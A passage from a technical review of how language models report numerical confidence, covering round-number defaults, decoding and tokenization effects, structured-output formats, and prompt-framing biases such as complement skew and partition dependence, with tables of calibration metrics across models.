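Rounding to the nearest 5 can therefore open a gap of at most 2.5 percentage points between a report and the observed frequency. The gap is usually smaller, because some estimates move up and others move down. Averages over the three datasets show much larger gaps:

| Model | Commonest number | Share of answers | Accuracy at that number | Gap beyond the rounding limit |
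|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 7.5 points |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 8.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 9.5 points |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 11.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 18.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 26.5 points |

If Gemini's estimates were calibrated and it rounded them to the nearest 5, at least 97.5% of the answers it marked 100 would be right. Rounding to the nearest 25 would lower that minimum to 87.5%. Rounding alone could produce the observed 79% only if Gemini chose between 0, 50 and 100, but it used 17 different numbers.

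The exact sizes of these gaps need to be replicated. In all six models, the gap between the most common number and the accuracy widens by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. This regularity is surprising because sampling error alone should move each figure by a point or two.

Most of each gap must come from something other than rounding. The model may overestimate its chance of being right, which is genuine miscalibration. Or it may have a *default number* that it writes for widely different estimates, such as 95 for both a 60% chance and a 98% chance. Defaults produce round numbers, as rounding does, but they can shift an estimate by more than $w/2$. Reporting $r$ for an event with probability $p$ adds $(r-p)^2$ to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 5 therefore adds at most about 0.0006, while writing 95% for an even chance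 adds 0.2025.

A single number can account for nearly all of a model's ECE. Gemini answered 100 in 68.4% of cases and was overconfident by 21 points in them, which contributes about 0.144 to its total ECE of 0.15. The contribution is 0.162 out of 0.17 for Qwen3-30B and 0.042 out of 0.08 for GPT-5.2. These shares are approximate because the usual ECE bins group 100 with nearby numbers.

### Testing for a default number

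The 0–20 scale provides a direct test of whether models merely round their estimates to the nearest 5 on the 0–100 scale. Its 21 whole numbers represent the same probabilities as the multiples of five from 0 to 100, so rounding alone should produce the same spread of answers on both scales. Instead, the answers were more varied on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's answers, a measure of their variety, rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to going from about three equally common numbers to about seven. LLaMA-4-Maverick's entropy rose from 1.95 to 3.02 bits.

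More variety is useful only if it carries information. Dai and Wang measure this with *metacognitive efficiency*, which describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They call confidence high if it exceeds 0.9 after rescaling to 0–1 (they also tried 0.95), and compute

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of right answers given with high confidence, $F$ is the same share for wrong answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Dividing the result by a matching measure of task performance gives the efficiency, which is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it carries all the information available.

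Efficiency was highest on the 0–20 scale for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B. It averaged 0.82 on that scale, against 0.76 on 0–100 and 0.70 on 0–5. But GPT-5.2's efficiency on MMLU rose only from 0.94 to 0.97, so most of the extra variety did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of the difference between scales may also come from the fixed cutoff, because "above 0.9" includes every number from 91 up on the 0–100 scale, only 19 and 20 on 0–20, and only 10 on 0–10.

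Shortening the scale by three points gives clearer evidence of a preference for particular numbers. On 0–100, Gemini chose the top of the scale for 68% of its answers. On 0–97, about 94% of its answers were multiples of five, so at most 6% can have been 97. If Gemini had meant "absolute certainty" by 100, it should have chosen 97 just as often. The effect on the probabilities was probably small, since 95 on this scale still stands for 98%. Efficiency fell by 0.02 for every model.

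Raising the bottom of the scale did more damage. On 60–100, efficiency dropped by 0.16 to 0.23, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled to 0.16. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points on 0–100 and about 3 on 60–100. Proportional rescaling would have reduced the range to 5 points, and keeping the old numbers would have left it at 12, so neither fits. Defining 60 as no confidence may also have clashed with its ordinary meaning of a 60% chance. A model that wrote 95 to mean 95% would have its confidence rescaled to 87.5%.

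The 3–38 scale, which has few familiar round numbers, gave the worst results. Efficiency fell to between 0.40 and 0.72, and between 9% and 21% of answers were clearly outside the permitted range. Still, 58% to 68% of answers were multiples of five.

When Dai and Wang reversed the labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty, GPT-5.2's efficiency on the 0–100 scale fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. This counts against the idea that models write a favorite number regardless of its meaning, because a fixed habit of writing 95 should have lowered efficiency far more. GPT-5.2 must have adjusted to the new labels, even if it still favored a few levels of confidence.

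The preference for round numbers does not depend on the main experiment's temperature of zero, at which a model always chooses the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0–100 scale were still multiples of five, compared with 94% at zero. The efficiency advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

Dai and Wang also examined the token probabilities of two open models where the confidence number begins. On a 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92% of the probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B, compared with 67% and 70% on a 0–20 scale. The preference therefore exists before decoding selects a number. Dai and Wang suggest that it comes from how often such numbers appear in training text, but later training or a vague estimate could produce the same probabilities.

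Defaults can also survive training that penalizes bad calibration. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score. ECE fell, but confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of math problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, a gap too large for rounding to the nearest 5 to explain.

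Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely producing other numbers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the answers it produces. They prove that the training signal for a confidence value is at most proportional to the probability of writing it, so a value with a 1% chance receives very little correction. When they fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence levels before reinforcement learning, both calibration and separation improved. The narrow choice of numbers was probably part of the problem, although the examples may also have taught the model to judge difficulty better.

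### How much calibration error comes from the scale

If switching from 0–100 to 0–20 lowers a model's ECE, the reduction gives a rough estimate of the part due to the scale:

| Model | ECE on 0–100 | ECE on 0–20 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 0.11 | 27% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.11 | 0.08 | 27% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.13 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 15% |
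| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 12% |

On this estimate, the scale accounts for between an eighth and three-eighths of the error. The percentages are imprecise because the ECE figures have only two decimals. For GPT-5.2, the reduction could be anywhere from 27% to 47%.

More seriously, ECE becomes unstable when answers cluster on a few numbers. If 90 and 95 fall into the same bin, errors in opposite directions can cancel, but if a bin edge separates them, both errors count. For the same GPT-5.2 answers on MMLU, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty. Two tables in *Beyond 0–100* give 0.07 and 0.082 for this same model, dataset and scale.

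Most of the improvement disappears when ECE is computed with equal-mass bins, which each hold about the same number of answers, instead of equal-width bins, which divide the scale into equal ranges. On MMLU, switching to the 0–20 scale lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-mass bins. LLaMA-4-Maverick's reduction was 0.033 with equal-width bins and 0.003 with equal-mass bins. With equal-mass bins, the scale accounts for about 5% of the error in each model. These bins are also imperfect here, because a number that makes up 40% of the answers has to fill several of them. But the estimated effect of the scale can shrink tenfold when the bins change, so it is not a sound basis for deciding how much of the error comes from the scale.

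Round numbers also mean something different on the new scale. Multiples of five on 0–20 stand for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and they made up 61% of GPT-5.2's confidence ratings on MMLU. Rounding to the nearest of them can shift a rating by up to 12.5 percentage points. If an overconfident model's most common rating moves from 95 out of 100 to 15 out of 20, its stated confidence falls from 95% to 75%, and its ECE may improve only because 75% is closer to its accuracy. A number out of 100 also reads naturally as a percentage, while a number out of 20 may look more like a grade, so changing the scale can change how the model interprets the question.

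Problems with known answers avoid some of this uncertainty because the error no longer depends on bins. Jhang put the percentages needed for a calculation into short stories and varied the response scale. A model can give a wrong answer by repeating a percentage from the story instead of combining the figures. On smaller scales, answers matched numbers in the prompt much less often but were further from the correct probability. Jhang notes that models may not have copied less, since a smaller scale can make a copied value harder to express.

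Coarser scales don't consistently help either. In *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Llama-3-8B did better on MMLU with a 0–10 scale, or with words such as "likely", than with a 0–100 scale. In Dai and Wang's data, the same model's efficiency was 0.70 on 0–10 and 0.71 on 0–100. The studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give no reason to prefer 0–10 in general.

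### Treating a rounded answer as an interval

In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari proposed a way to analyze rounded probabilities without guessing the exact figure behind each one. The researcher infers how a person rounds from that person's answers to many questions, then replaces each answer with the interval it could represent.

Giustinelli and colleagues refined the method after finding that about half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. Suppose someone answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The outer answers suggest rounding to the nearest 5 and the middle ones rounding to the nearest 10, so the intervals are:

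| Answer | Interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 30 | 25 to 35 |
| 60 | 55 to 65 |
| 85 | 82.5 to 87.5 |

The method assumes that the true belief lies somewhere in the interval, not necessarily in the middle. An interval that is too wide makes the conclusions less precise, but one that is too narrow can make them wrong, so Giustinelli and colleagues require at least two sufficiently fine answers before they infer a fine degree of rounding.

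That rule suits people who answered about 107 questions on average, but it would fail for a model that answered 3,136. Roughly 180 of GPT-5.2's answers were not multiples of five. Under the survey rule, a handful of these would be enough to classify the model as rounding to the nearest 1, and an answer of 95 would become an interval from 94.5 to 95.5. A study of models would need a rule based on the share of answers that are not multiples of five, rather than their number.

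Intervals let a calibration study exclude any error that rounding could have caused. For GPT-5.2's answers of 95, an interval from 92.5 to 97.5 leaves the 7.5-point gap shown in the table above. Intervals also guard against false conclusions about small changes. If a new prompt raises an estimate from 92.4% to 92.6%, rounding to the nearest 5 changes the answer from 90% to 95%. If the prompt raises the estimate from 93% to 97%, the rounded answer stays at 95%.

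But interval methods don't solve the problem of default answers. Giustinelli and colleagues cite a hypothesis that some people answer 50 when they have no idea of the probability. An interval from 45 to 55 would then misrepresent what they believe. An interval from 0 to 100 couldn't be wrong, but it would contain no information. A model's 95 raises the same problem if the model also writes 95 when its estimate is as low as 60%.

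The reason for rounding matters too. Manski and Molinari suggest that people may round to simplify communication or to show that their knowledge is incomplete. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* cites research in which typical forecasters favored multiples of 10%, while the best ones used single percentage points. But finer numbers do not make a forecast accurate. The models' answers were fine-grained but miscalibrated, and adding decimals to them would not change that.

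Manski and Molinari recommend follow-up questions about how much people round and why. The Health and Retirement Study asks respondents who won't state their exact income whether it lies above or below a series of thresholds. A researcher could similarly ask a model that has marked an answer 95, in separate conversations, whether the chance of being right is above 80% and whether it is above 90%. If the model often answers no to the 90% question, then 95 was probably a default. If it consistently answers yes but is right only 85% of the time, genuine overconfidence becomes more likely, provided that the model doesn't tend to answer yes regardless of the question.

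## How decoding turns a distribution over numbers into one number

Just before a language model prints a probability, it has a distribution over all the numbers it could print. Decoding reduces that distribution to one number. Suppose a user asks for the percent chance of a rare event, and the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "1", 0.25 to "2", 0.20 to "5" and 0.15 to "10". Assume for now that each number is a single token.

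Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token, reports 1%. Sampling reports 10% about one time in seven. A researcher who can see the token probabilities can instead compute the mean:

$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 5 + 0.15 \times 10 = 3.4$$

Two common settings, top-p truncation and temperature, change the distribution before the draw. Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $p$, discards the others and rescales those it kept. At $p=0.8$ it keeps "1", "2" and "5", whose probabilities sum to 0.85, and the mean falls to 1.9/0.85, or about 2.2. A higher temperature raises the mean because it gives more weight to the larger, less likely numbers.

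| Readout | Report |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 1% |
| Mean after top-p truncation at 0.8 | 2.2% |
| Mean at $T=0.5$ | 2.5% |
| Mean at $T=1$ | 3.4% |
| Mean at $T=2$ | 3.9% |

The average of many sampled answers approaches these means. Some providers reveal only the few most probable tokens, which also truncates the distribution. If only the top two were revealed, the mean would be 1.4%.

The mean exceeds the greedy report here because the model's numbers can spread upward but can't go below zero. Near 100%, the mean falls below the greedy report. If the model's numbers are 99, 98, 95 and 90 with the same four probabilities, greedy decoding reports 99% and the mean is 96.6%. If these two kinds of events happen 1% and 99% of the time, the greedy reports have a calibration slope of 1, while the means are compressed toward 50%, with a slope of about 1.37. If the events happen 3.4% and 96.6% of the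 time, the means are calibrated and the greedy reports are too extreme, with a slope of 0.73.

Reporting a single sampled number has an additional cost. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, prove that a sampled report $r$ with mean $\bar r$ adds its variance $v$ to the expected squared error against any target $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-t)^2] = (\bar r - t)^2 + v$$

In the example, $v$ is 0.00098, so even if the event's true chance is exactly 3.4%, a sampled report gets a worse expected Brier score than the greedy 1%, whose squared error from the true chance is 0.00058. The sampled report does better on the log score. Its expected penalty above the minimum is 0.014, compared with 0.018 for the greedy report, because the log score heavily penalizes a report of 1% when the event happens.

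Most comparisons of the mean with the greedy choice use models that grade text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score or rank pairs of answers, and the mean agreed with human preferences more often than the greedy choice in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole score distribution usually works better. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), this is because greedy decoding gives the same score for different distributions. A model whose most likely answer is "1" reports 1% whether it puts 0.40 or 0.95 on that answer. These results show that the discarded probabilities carry information, but they don't establish that the mean is calibrated, because a grade is not the probability of an event.

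*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) applied the mean to forecasts. Its system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a Brier score of .186 on 72 events, against .236 for GPT-4o used in the ordinary way. The system also searched news and trends and recalibrated its forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mean contributed to the improvement.

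### Numbers made of several digits

Some models write each digit as a separate token. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) cites Google's Gemma, which needs at least three tokens for "100". With this tokenization, "1" and "10" in the rare-event example begin with the same token. The model first chooses among "1" (0.55), "2" (0.25) and "5" (0.20). After a "1", it stops with probability 0.73 and otherwise adds a zero. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) points out that the order of magnitude often depends on late tokens like these, which place the decimal point or end the number.

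Top-p truncation acts on each token, so its effect depends on how the model splits numbers. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the first digits "1" and "2" just reach the threshold at $p=0.8$. Decoding then drops "5" but keeps "10", which starts with "1", and the mean is 3.0% instead of 2.2%.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable number. Suppose "2" has a probability of 0.35, "1" has 0.25, and "10" and "5" have 0.20 each. The most probable first digit is "1", at 0.45, because both "1" and "10" start with it. Stopping is then more likely than adding a zero, so the model prints 1.

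### Recovering the mean from printed digits

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* measures how much information the printed number loses. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B labeled 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and rated its confidence in each label from 0 to 100. It used eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its ratings were 95.

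With so few values, a user who wants to discard doubtful labels has few thresholds to choose from. One threshold discarded 23.6% of the labels and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold discarded 39.7%.

The study's remedy, *verbalization logprobs*, weights each possible digit by its token probability:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(x_2=d)$$

where $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. The main measure is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user discards more of the least confident ones. A larger area means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. These are the averages over SST-2 and three other classification datasets:

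| Measure | Printed number | Weighted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | .713 | .736 |
| ECE | .235 | .234 |
| Share of answers at the five commonest values | 92% | 1% |

The area grew by 2.3 points without extra computation. On SST-2, a user could now reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels. But ECE hardly changed. Greedy decoding had hidden differences between answers, while the average overconfidence was already in the digit probabilities.

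The formula treats the two digits as independent. The distribution of the units digit depends on the tens digit, but providers usually return it only for the tens digit that the model printed. Suppose a model gives 95 a probability of 0.6 and 80 a probability of 0.4. The true mean is 89. If the model prints "9" first, the formula gets 86 from the tens digit and adds 5 for the units digit, which makes 91.

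A two-point error matters little for an answer near 90. But the formula assumes that every number has two digits, so it fails for tail probabilities. In the rare-event example, it would count a first "5" as fifty and return 20.5% instead of 3.4%. To compute the mean correctly, a researcher has to continue separately from each possible first digit and multiply the probabilities at each step.

The clustering of printed numbers also affects comparisons between methods. To calculate the area under the curve, an analyst has to fill the gaps between the available thresholds. Linear interpolation joins them with straight lines, as if a user could choose any point in between. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next real threshold. For Qwen3-32B, this choice reordered the methods:

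| Source of confidence | Linear (rank) | Stepwise (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled labels | .808 (1) | .683 (5) |
| Printed number | .758 (2) | .713 (4) |
| Printed number for the better of two guesses | .757 (3) | .731 (2) |
| Mean of four sampled numbers | .741 (4) | .734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | .723 (5) | .723 (3) |

Agreement among four labels takes very few values, so its area gains the most from the straight lines joining points on the curve. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user has discarded every question. If all four labels agree on 85% of the questions, and 75% of those labels are right, a straight line from that point to the end adds about 11 points to the area, although no user could obtain the accuracy along that line.

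Rounded odds distorted Walls and Busche's test statistics in a similar way, and the digit probabilities correspond to their exact odds. Comparing the digit probabilities with the numbers the model prints isolates the effect of decoding, because the model, prompt and question stay the same.

Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison using Qwen3-8B and versions they had trained on mathematics or code. They replaced each sampled confidence number with the mean over its digits. They measured AUROC, which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For the original Qwen3-8B on mathematics, AUROC rose from .644 to .765, but ECE fell only from .472 to .442. Across all models and tasks, the change in ECE ranged from a 7% increase to a 17% reduction. In both studies, removing decoding noise left most of the calibration error in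 place.

### Formats that a schema or grammar enforces

Software often needs a probability in a fixed format, such as a JSON field. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it with a grammar. Enforcement sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the rest.

This masking guarantees a valid output but can distort the probabilities of valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1, and the model assigns every string the same probability. Among the valid strings, 00000 should therefore have a probability of 1/17. But the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 is generated with a probability of 1/2. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that avoiding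 this distortion in general requires weighting each token's probability by the model's probability of completing a valid output after it.

The same mechanism can produce false certainty. Suppose a schema accepts only whole percentages, and without it a model would write "1" with probability 0.65, "0.5" with probability 0.30 and "0" with probability 0.05. Excluding "0.5" and renormalizing would give "0" a probability of 0.07. Under masking, however, the model begins with "0" 35% of the time, because "0.5" and "0" both start that way. It then can't add a decimal point, so it reports 0%. If the event happens, the log penalty is infinite. The distortion is small when the model would have written an allowed token anyway. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), it grows as the allowed tokens' share of the probability shrinks.

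There is little evidence on whether formats change reported probabilities in practice. In the closest study, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested eleven open models on five classification tasks. When they restricted output to the permitted labels and computed confidence from the labels' total token probabilities, average ECE was .223 in plain text and .222 in JSON. When they divided the log-probabilities by label length, ECE rose from .213 in plain text to .249 in JSON, and accuracy fell by four points.

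Those are probabilities of labels, not numbers a model wrote. Cook and Song collected written confidence only in JSON, which they requested but did not enforce, so they have no plain-text result for comparison. In that JSON, asking for confidence after the label instead of before it raised AUROC from .618 to .658 but lowered ECE only from .217 to .212.

Asking for JSON can change which answer a model gives. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models to pick a word. The most common answer made up 41% of replies in plain text and 64% in JSON. Across 31 such prompts, enforcing the format as well as requesting it made almost no further difference. If confidence numbers respond the same way, asking for JSON would make 95 even more common, but Parikh tested only words.

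Studies disagree about how structured output affects task accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON grammar on math problems lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, while requesting JSON without enforcing it lowered accuracy only a little. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that enforcement improves accuracy when the prompt and expected format stay the same. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo found that models trained to follow instructions often did worse at generating text under constraints but remained stable at classification. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) compared decisions in JSON and free text and found a negligible difference.

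An output format that lowers accuracy can raise ECE even if it doesn't change the confidence numbers. If a model keeps writing 95 while its accuracy falls by 25 points, its overconfidence grows by 25 points. An experiment on reported probabilities should therefore hold the answer and the reasoning before it constant, and compare the distributions over confidence numbers in plain text, requested JSON and enforced JSON.

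### What the spread over numbers represents

The spread of a model's distribution over numbers differs from its uncertainty about the event. A model that knows a coin is fair can put all its probability on "50", leaving no spread even though the outcome is as uncertain as possible. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models toward this ideal, in which a model prints 67% if its answer has a 66.7% chance of being right.

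The spread could instead represent uncertainty about the chance itself. If the model in the rare-event example is unsure whether the chance is 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and its token probabilities reflect how plausible each figure is, the overall probability of the event is the mean, 3.4%. But the spread may also come from a tendency to write familiar numbers. Suppose the model's estimate is firmly 1%, but one time in five it writes a familiar number instead, and those numbers average 13%. The mean is again 3.4%, but the greedy report of 1% matches the model's estimate.

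A bias toward familiar numbers can't easily explain Fan and colleagues' results on its own. If the alternative digits had nothing to do with the question, averaging over them would not have raised AUROC by 12 points. Better ranking still doesn't prove that the mean is the model's estimate, since digits can carry information about correctness and still be biased.

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures a model's bias toward certain numbers directly, by prompting it for random numbers in many different wordings and averaging the token probabilities. Numbers that are common in this task may reflect the same bias when they appear in a probability report.

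A narrow spread doesn't prove that the estimate is stable either. When GPT-4o explained its grades before giving them, the average standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 10% of the scale to 4% on one benchmark. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning. The token probabilities after that explanation don't show what grade the model would have given after a different one.

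Variation between repeated answers is hard to interpret. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), a Claude model's confidence ratings for the same question had a standard deviation of .021 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and .127 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Adding the ratings to another confidence measure improved the separation of right from wrong answers by .112 on MMLU-Pro but only .006 on GPQA. The larger variation on GPQA may have been noise, or the model may have been less sure of its chances on harder questions.

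Questions with a known chance could help separate these explanations. If a box holds 1,000 balls and 34 of them win, the chance of drawing a winner is exactly 3.4%, so any spread in the model's answers comes from a habit of favoring certain numbers or from faulty arithmetic. A researcher could compare that spread with the spread for a real forecast near 3.4%. Only the excess could represent uncertainty about the event's chance.

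## Prompt wording, answer options and the framing of the question

A user can ask a language model for the chance that a student will pass an exam or the chance that the student will fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one depends on the wording, so the prompt affects the measurement, as the number scale and the decoding rule do. The prompt's effect is harder to study than theirs because new wording can change the model's estimate as well as how the model reports it.

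### Asking for an event or its complement

*OptimismBench* contains 60 short scenarios about exams, product launches, exercise routines and similar matters. Sixteen models gave the probability of the good outcome and, separately, of the bad one. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two answers in percent, the benchmark's measure is

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-) = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

averaged over the scenarios. Fourteen models had a positive skew, up to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative one. The paper interprets a positive skew as optimism.

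However, a consistently optimistic model would have no skew at all. If it overestimates the chance of passing by ten points and underestimates the chance of failing by ten, the errors cancel in the sum. Suppose the model's estimate for the good outcome is $P$, and it adds an amount $a$ to whichever outcome the question names:

$$s^+ = P + a, \qquad s^- = (100 - P) + a, \qquad \text{Skew} = 2a$$

$P$ cancels out, whether it is too high, too low or exactly right. On this reading, the skew measures an excess for the named outcome, between −3.9 and +8.3 points per question. GPT-5.4-mini fits this reading well, averaging 57.3% for good outcomes and 55.8% for bad ones. A model that added points only to good outcomes would also have a positive skew, so the test can't exclude wishful thinking. But a 2025 paper that Stacy Marsella co-wrote found only limited wishful thinking in language models, in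 experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was in games of chance, natural disasters and sports.

If the excess is the same for both questions, averaging $s^+$ with $100 - s^-$ removes it. This can raise or lower the estimate for a single scenario. GPT-5.4, whose mean skew is +10.0, gave one student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, so averaging 72% with 80% raises the estimate for passing to 76%.

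The models had no skew on 15 control questions that stated the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as the chance of drawing a heart, so they can write the right number once they have it. The skew appears when they have to estimate the probability themselves, and later training can raise or lower it. Compared with their base models, the skew was 5.6 to 16.2 points lower in five Qwen chat models and 15.2 to 40.9 points higher in four Llama chat models.

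The complement test can't detect compression of probabilities toward 50%. A model that reports 11.6% for an event with a 2% chance, and 88.4% for its complement, passes because the two estimates sum to 100%.

### How many outcomes the question lists

People make an error of this kind when they divide probability among listed outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that their answers lean toward equal shares for every outcome on the list, whatever the list happens to be. They call this *partition dependence*. Their explanation is that people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) models a judged probability as a linear combination of the support for the event and a term for prior belief. With $n$ listed outcomes, a simple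 version is

$$\text{report} = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,p$$

where $p$ is the person's or model's estimate and $\lambda$ is the weight on equal shares. For $p = 2\%$ and $\lambda = 0.2$:

| Outcomes listed | Equal share | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 2% | 2.0% |

A yes-or-no question distorts the reported probability of a rare event most. With two outcomes, the formula pulls reports toward 50%, and the calibration slope between events at 2% and 98% is about 1.9. With ten outcomes, it pulls reports toward 10%, so an event with a 50% chance is reported as 42%.

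The formula also leads to a test. A researcher keeps the event the same, splits "anything else" into one, three or nine alternatives, and compares the reports. For lists of $m$ and $n$ outcomes,

$$r_m - r_n = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The estimate $p$ cancels, so this calculation doesn't require the right answer. The reports of 11.6% and 3.6% give $\lambda = 0.08/0.4 = 0.2$, and substituting $\lambda$ back gives $p = 2\%$. With three or more list lengths, the reports should lie on a straight line when plotted against $1/n$. An excess that follows this line comes from the option list. If the model instead divided the log-odds of every estimate by 1.56, it would report 7.6% for all four lists.

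Rounding can distort the result of this test. If the model rounds to the nearest 5, it reports 10% and 5%, and the estimated $\lambda$ falls to 0.125. Naming nine rival candidates may also lead the model to consider strong contenders it would otherwise have missed, which changes the estimate itself. The researcher can prevent this by naming all of them in the background text every time and varying only the list of answers. Fox and Clemen considered whether people think more about outcomes that a list spells out, and concluded that this could not fully explain their results.

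The evidence for partition dependence comes from studies of people. In Fox and Clemen's five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds it more dependent on context than expected. If models resemble people in this respect, $\lambda$ will differ between topics, and a value measured on obscure elections won't apply to familiar ones. The order and labels of the options can also matter, at least for token probabilities. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024), token probabilities favored some options, such as the first, even though the prompt had described the options as equally likely.

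### Rating rival claims one at a time

Naming a single claim can also raise its probability. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. It may assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this *suggestibility*, and assume that it multiplies the model's confidence in all rival claims by the same factor $\beta$. Since the true probabilities of claims that exclude each other can add up to at most 1, the sum of the reports gives an estimate of $\beta$:

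$$\text{corrected confidence} = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1, \sum_{c} f(c)\right)}$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the model's own answer, and the sum runs over that answer and several alternatives (distractors) that the model generates. For example, two claims at 60% each become 50% each. The full method, DINCO, gives less weight to distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. It then averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the model's answer.

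For trivia questions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked whether an answer was correct and took confidence from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Dividing by the sum had these effects before any averaging with sampled answers:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .240 | .171 | .817 | .853 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | .387 | .084 | .720 | .806 |
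| Llama-3.2-3B | .189 | .168 | .826 | .845 |
| Gemma-3-4B | .300 | .218 | .702 | .791 |

The method reduces ECE by 11% to 78%, but some of that reduction may not come from removing measurement error. Dividing by a number above 1 lowers confidence, which helps any overconfident model. The rise in AUROC shows that the method does more than lower confidence equally on every answer. It may remove suggestibility, or it may add useful information about the strength of the rival claims that the first answer didn't reflect. Weighting the distractors also matters a great deal, since without it Qwen3-8B's ECE was .358, worse than with no correction.

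As in the test with compound events, the model must rate each candidate in a separate conversation, because if it rates them all in one answer it can make the numbers add up. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of .338 when it listed several answers with written probabilities. When it rated the same candidates separately and the researchers divided each rating by the sum, ECE fell to .213 and AUROC fell slightly, from .632 to .607. Calibration improved but the ranking of answers did not, which suggests that much of the difference lay in how the model expressed its confidence.

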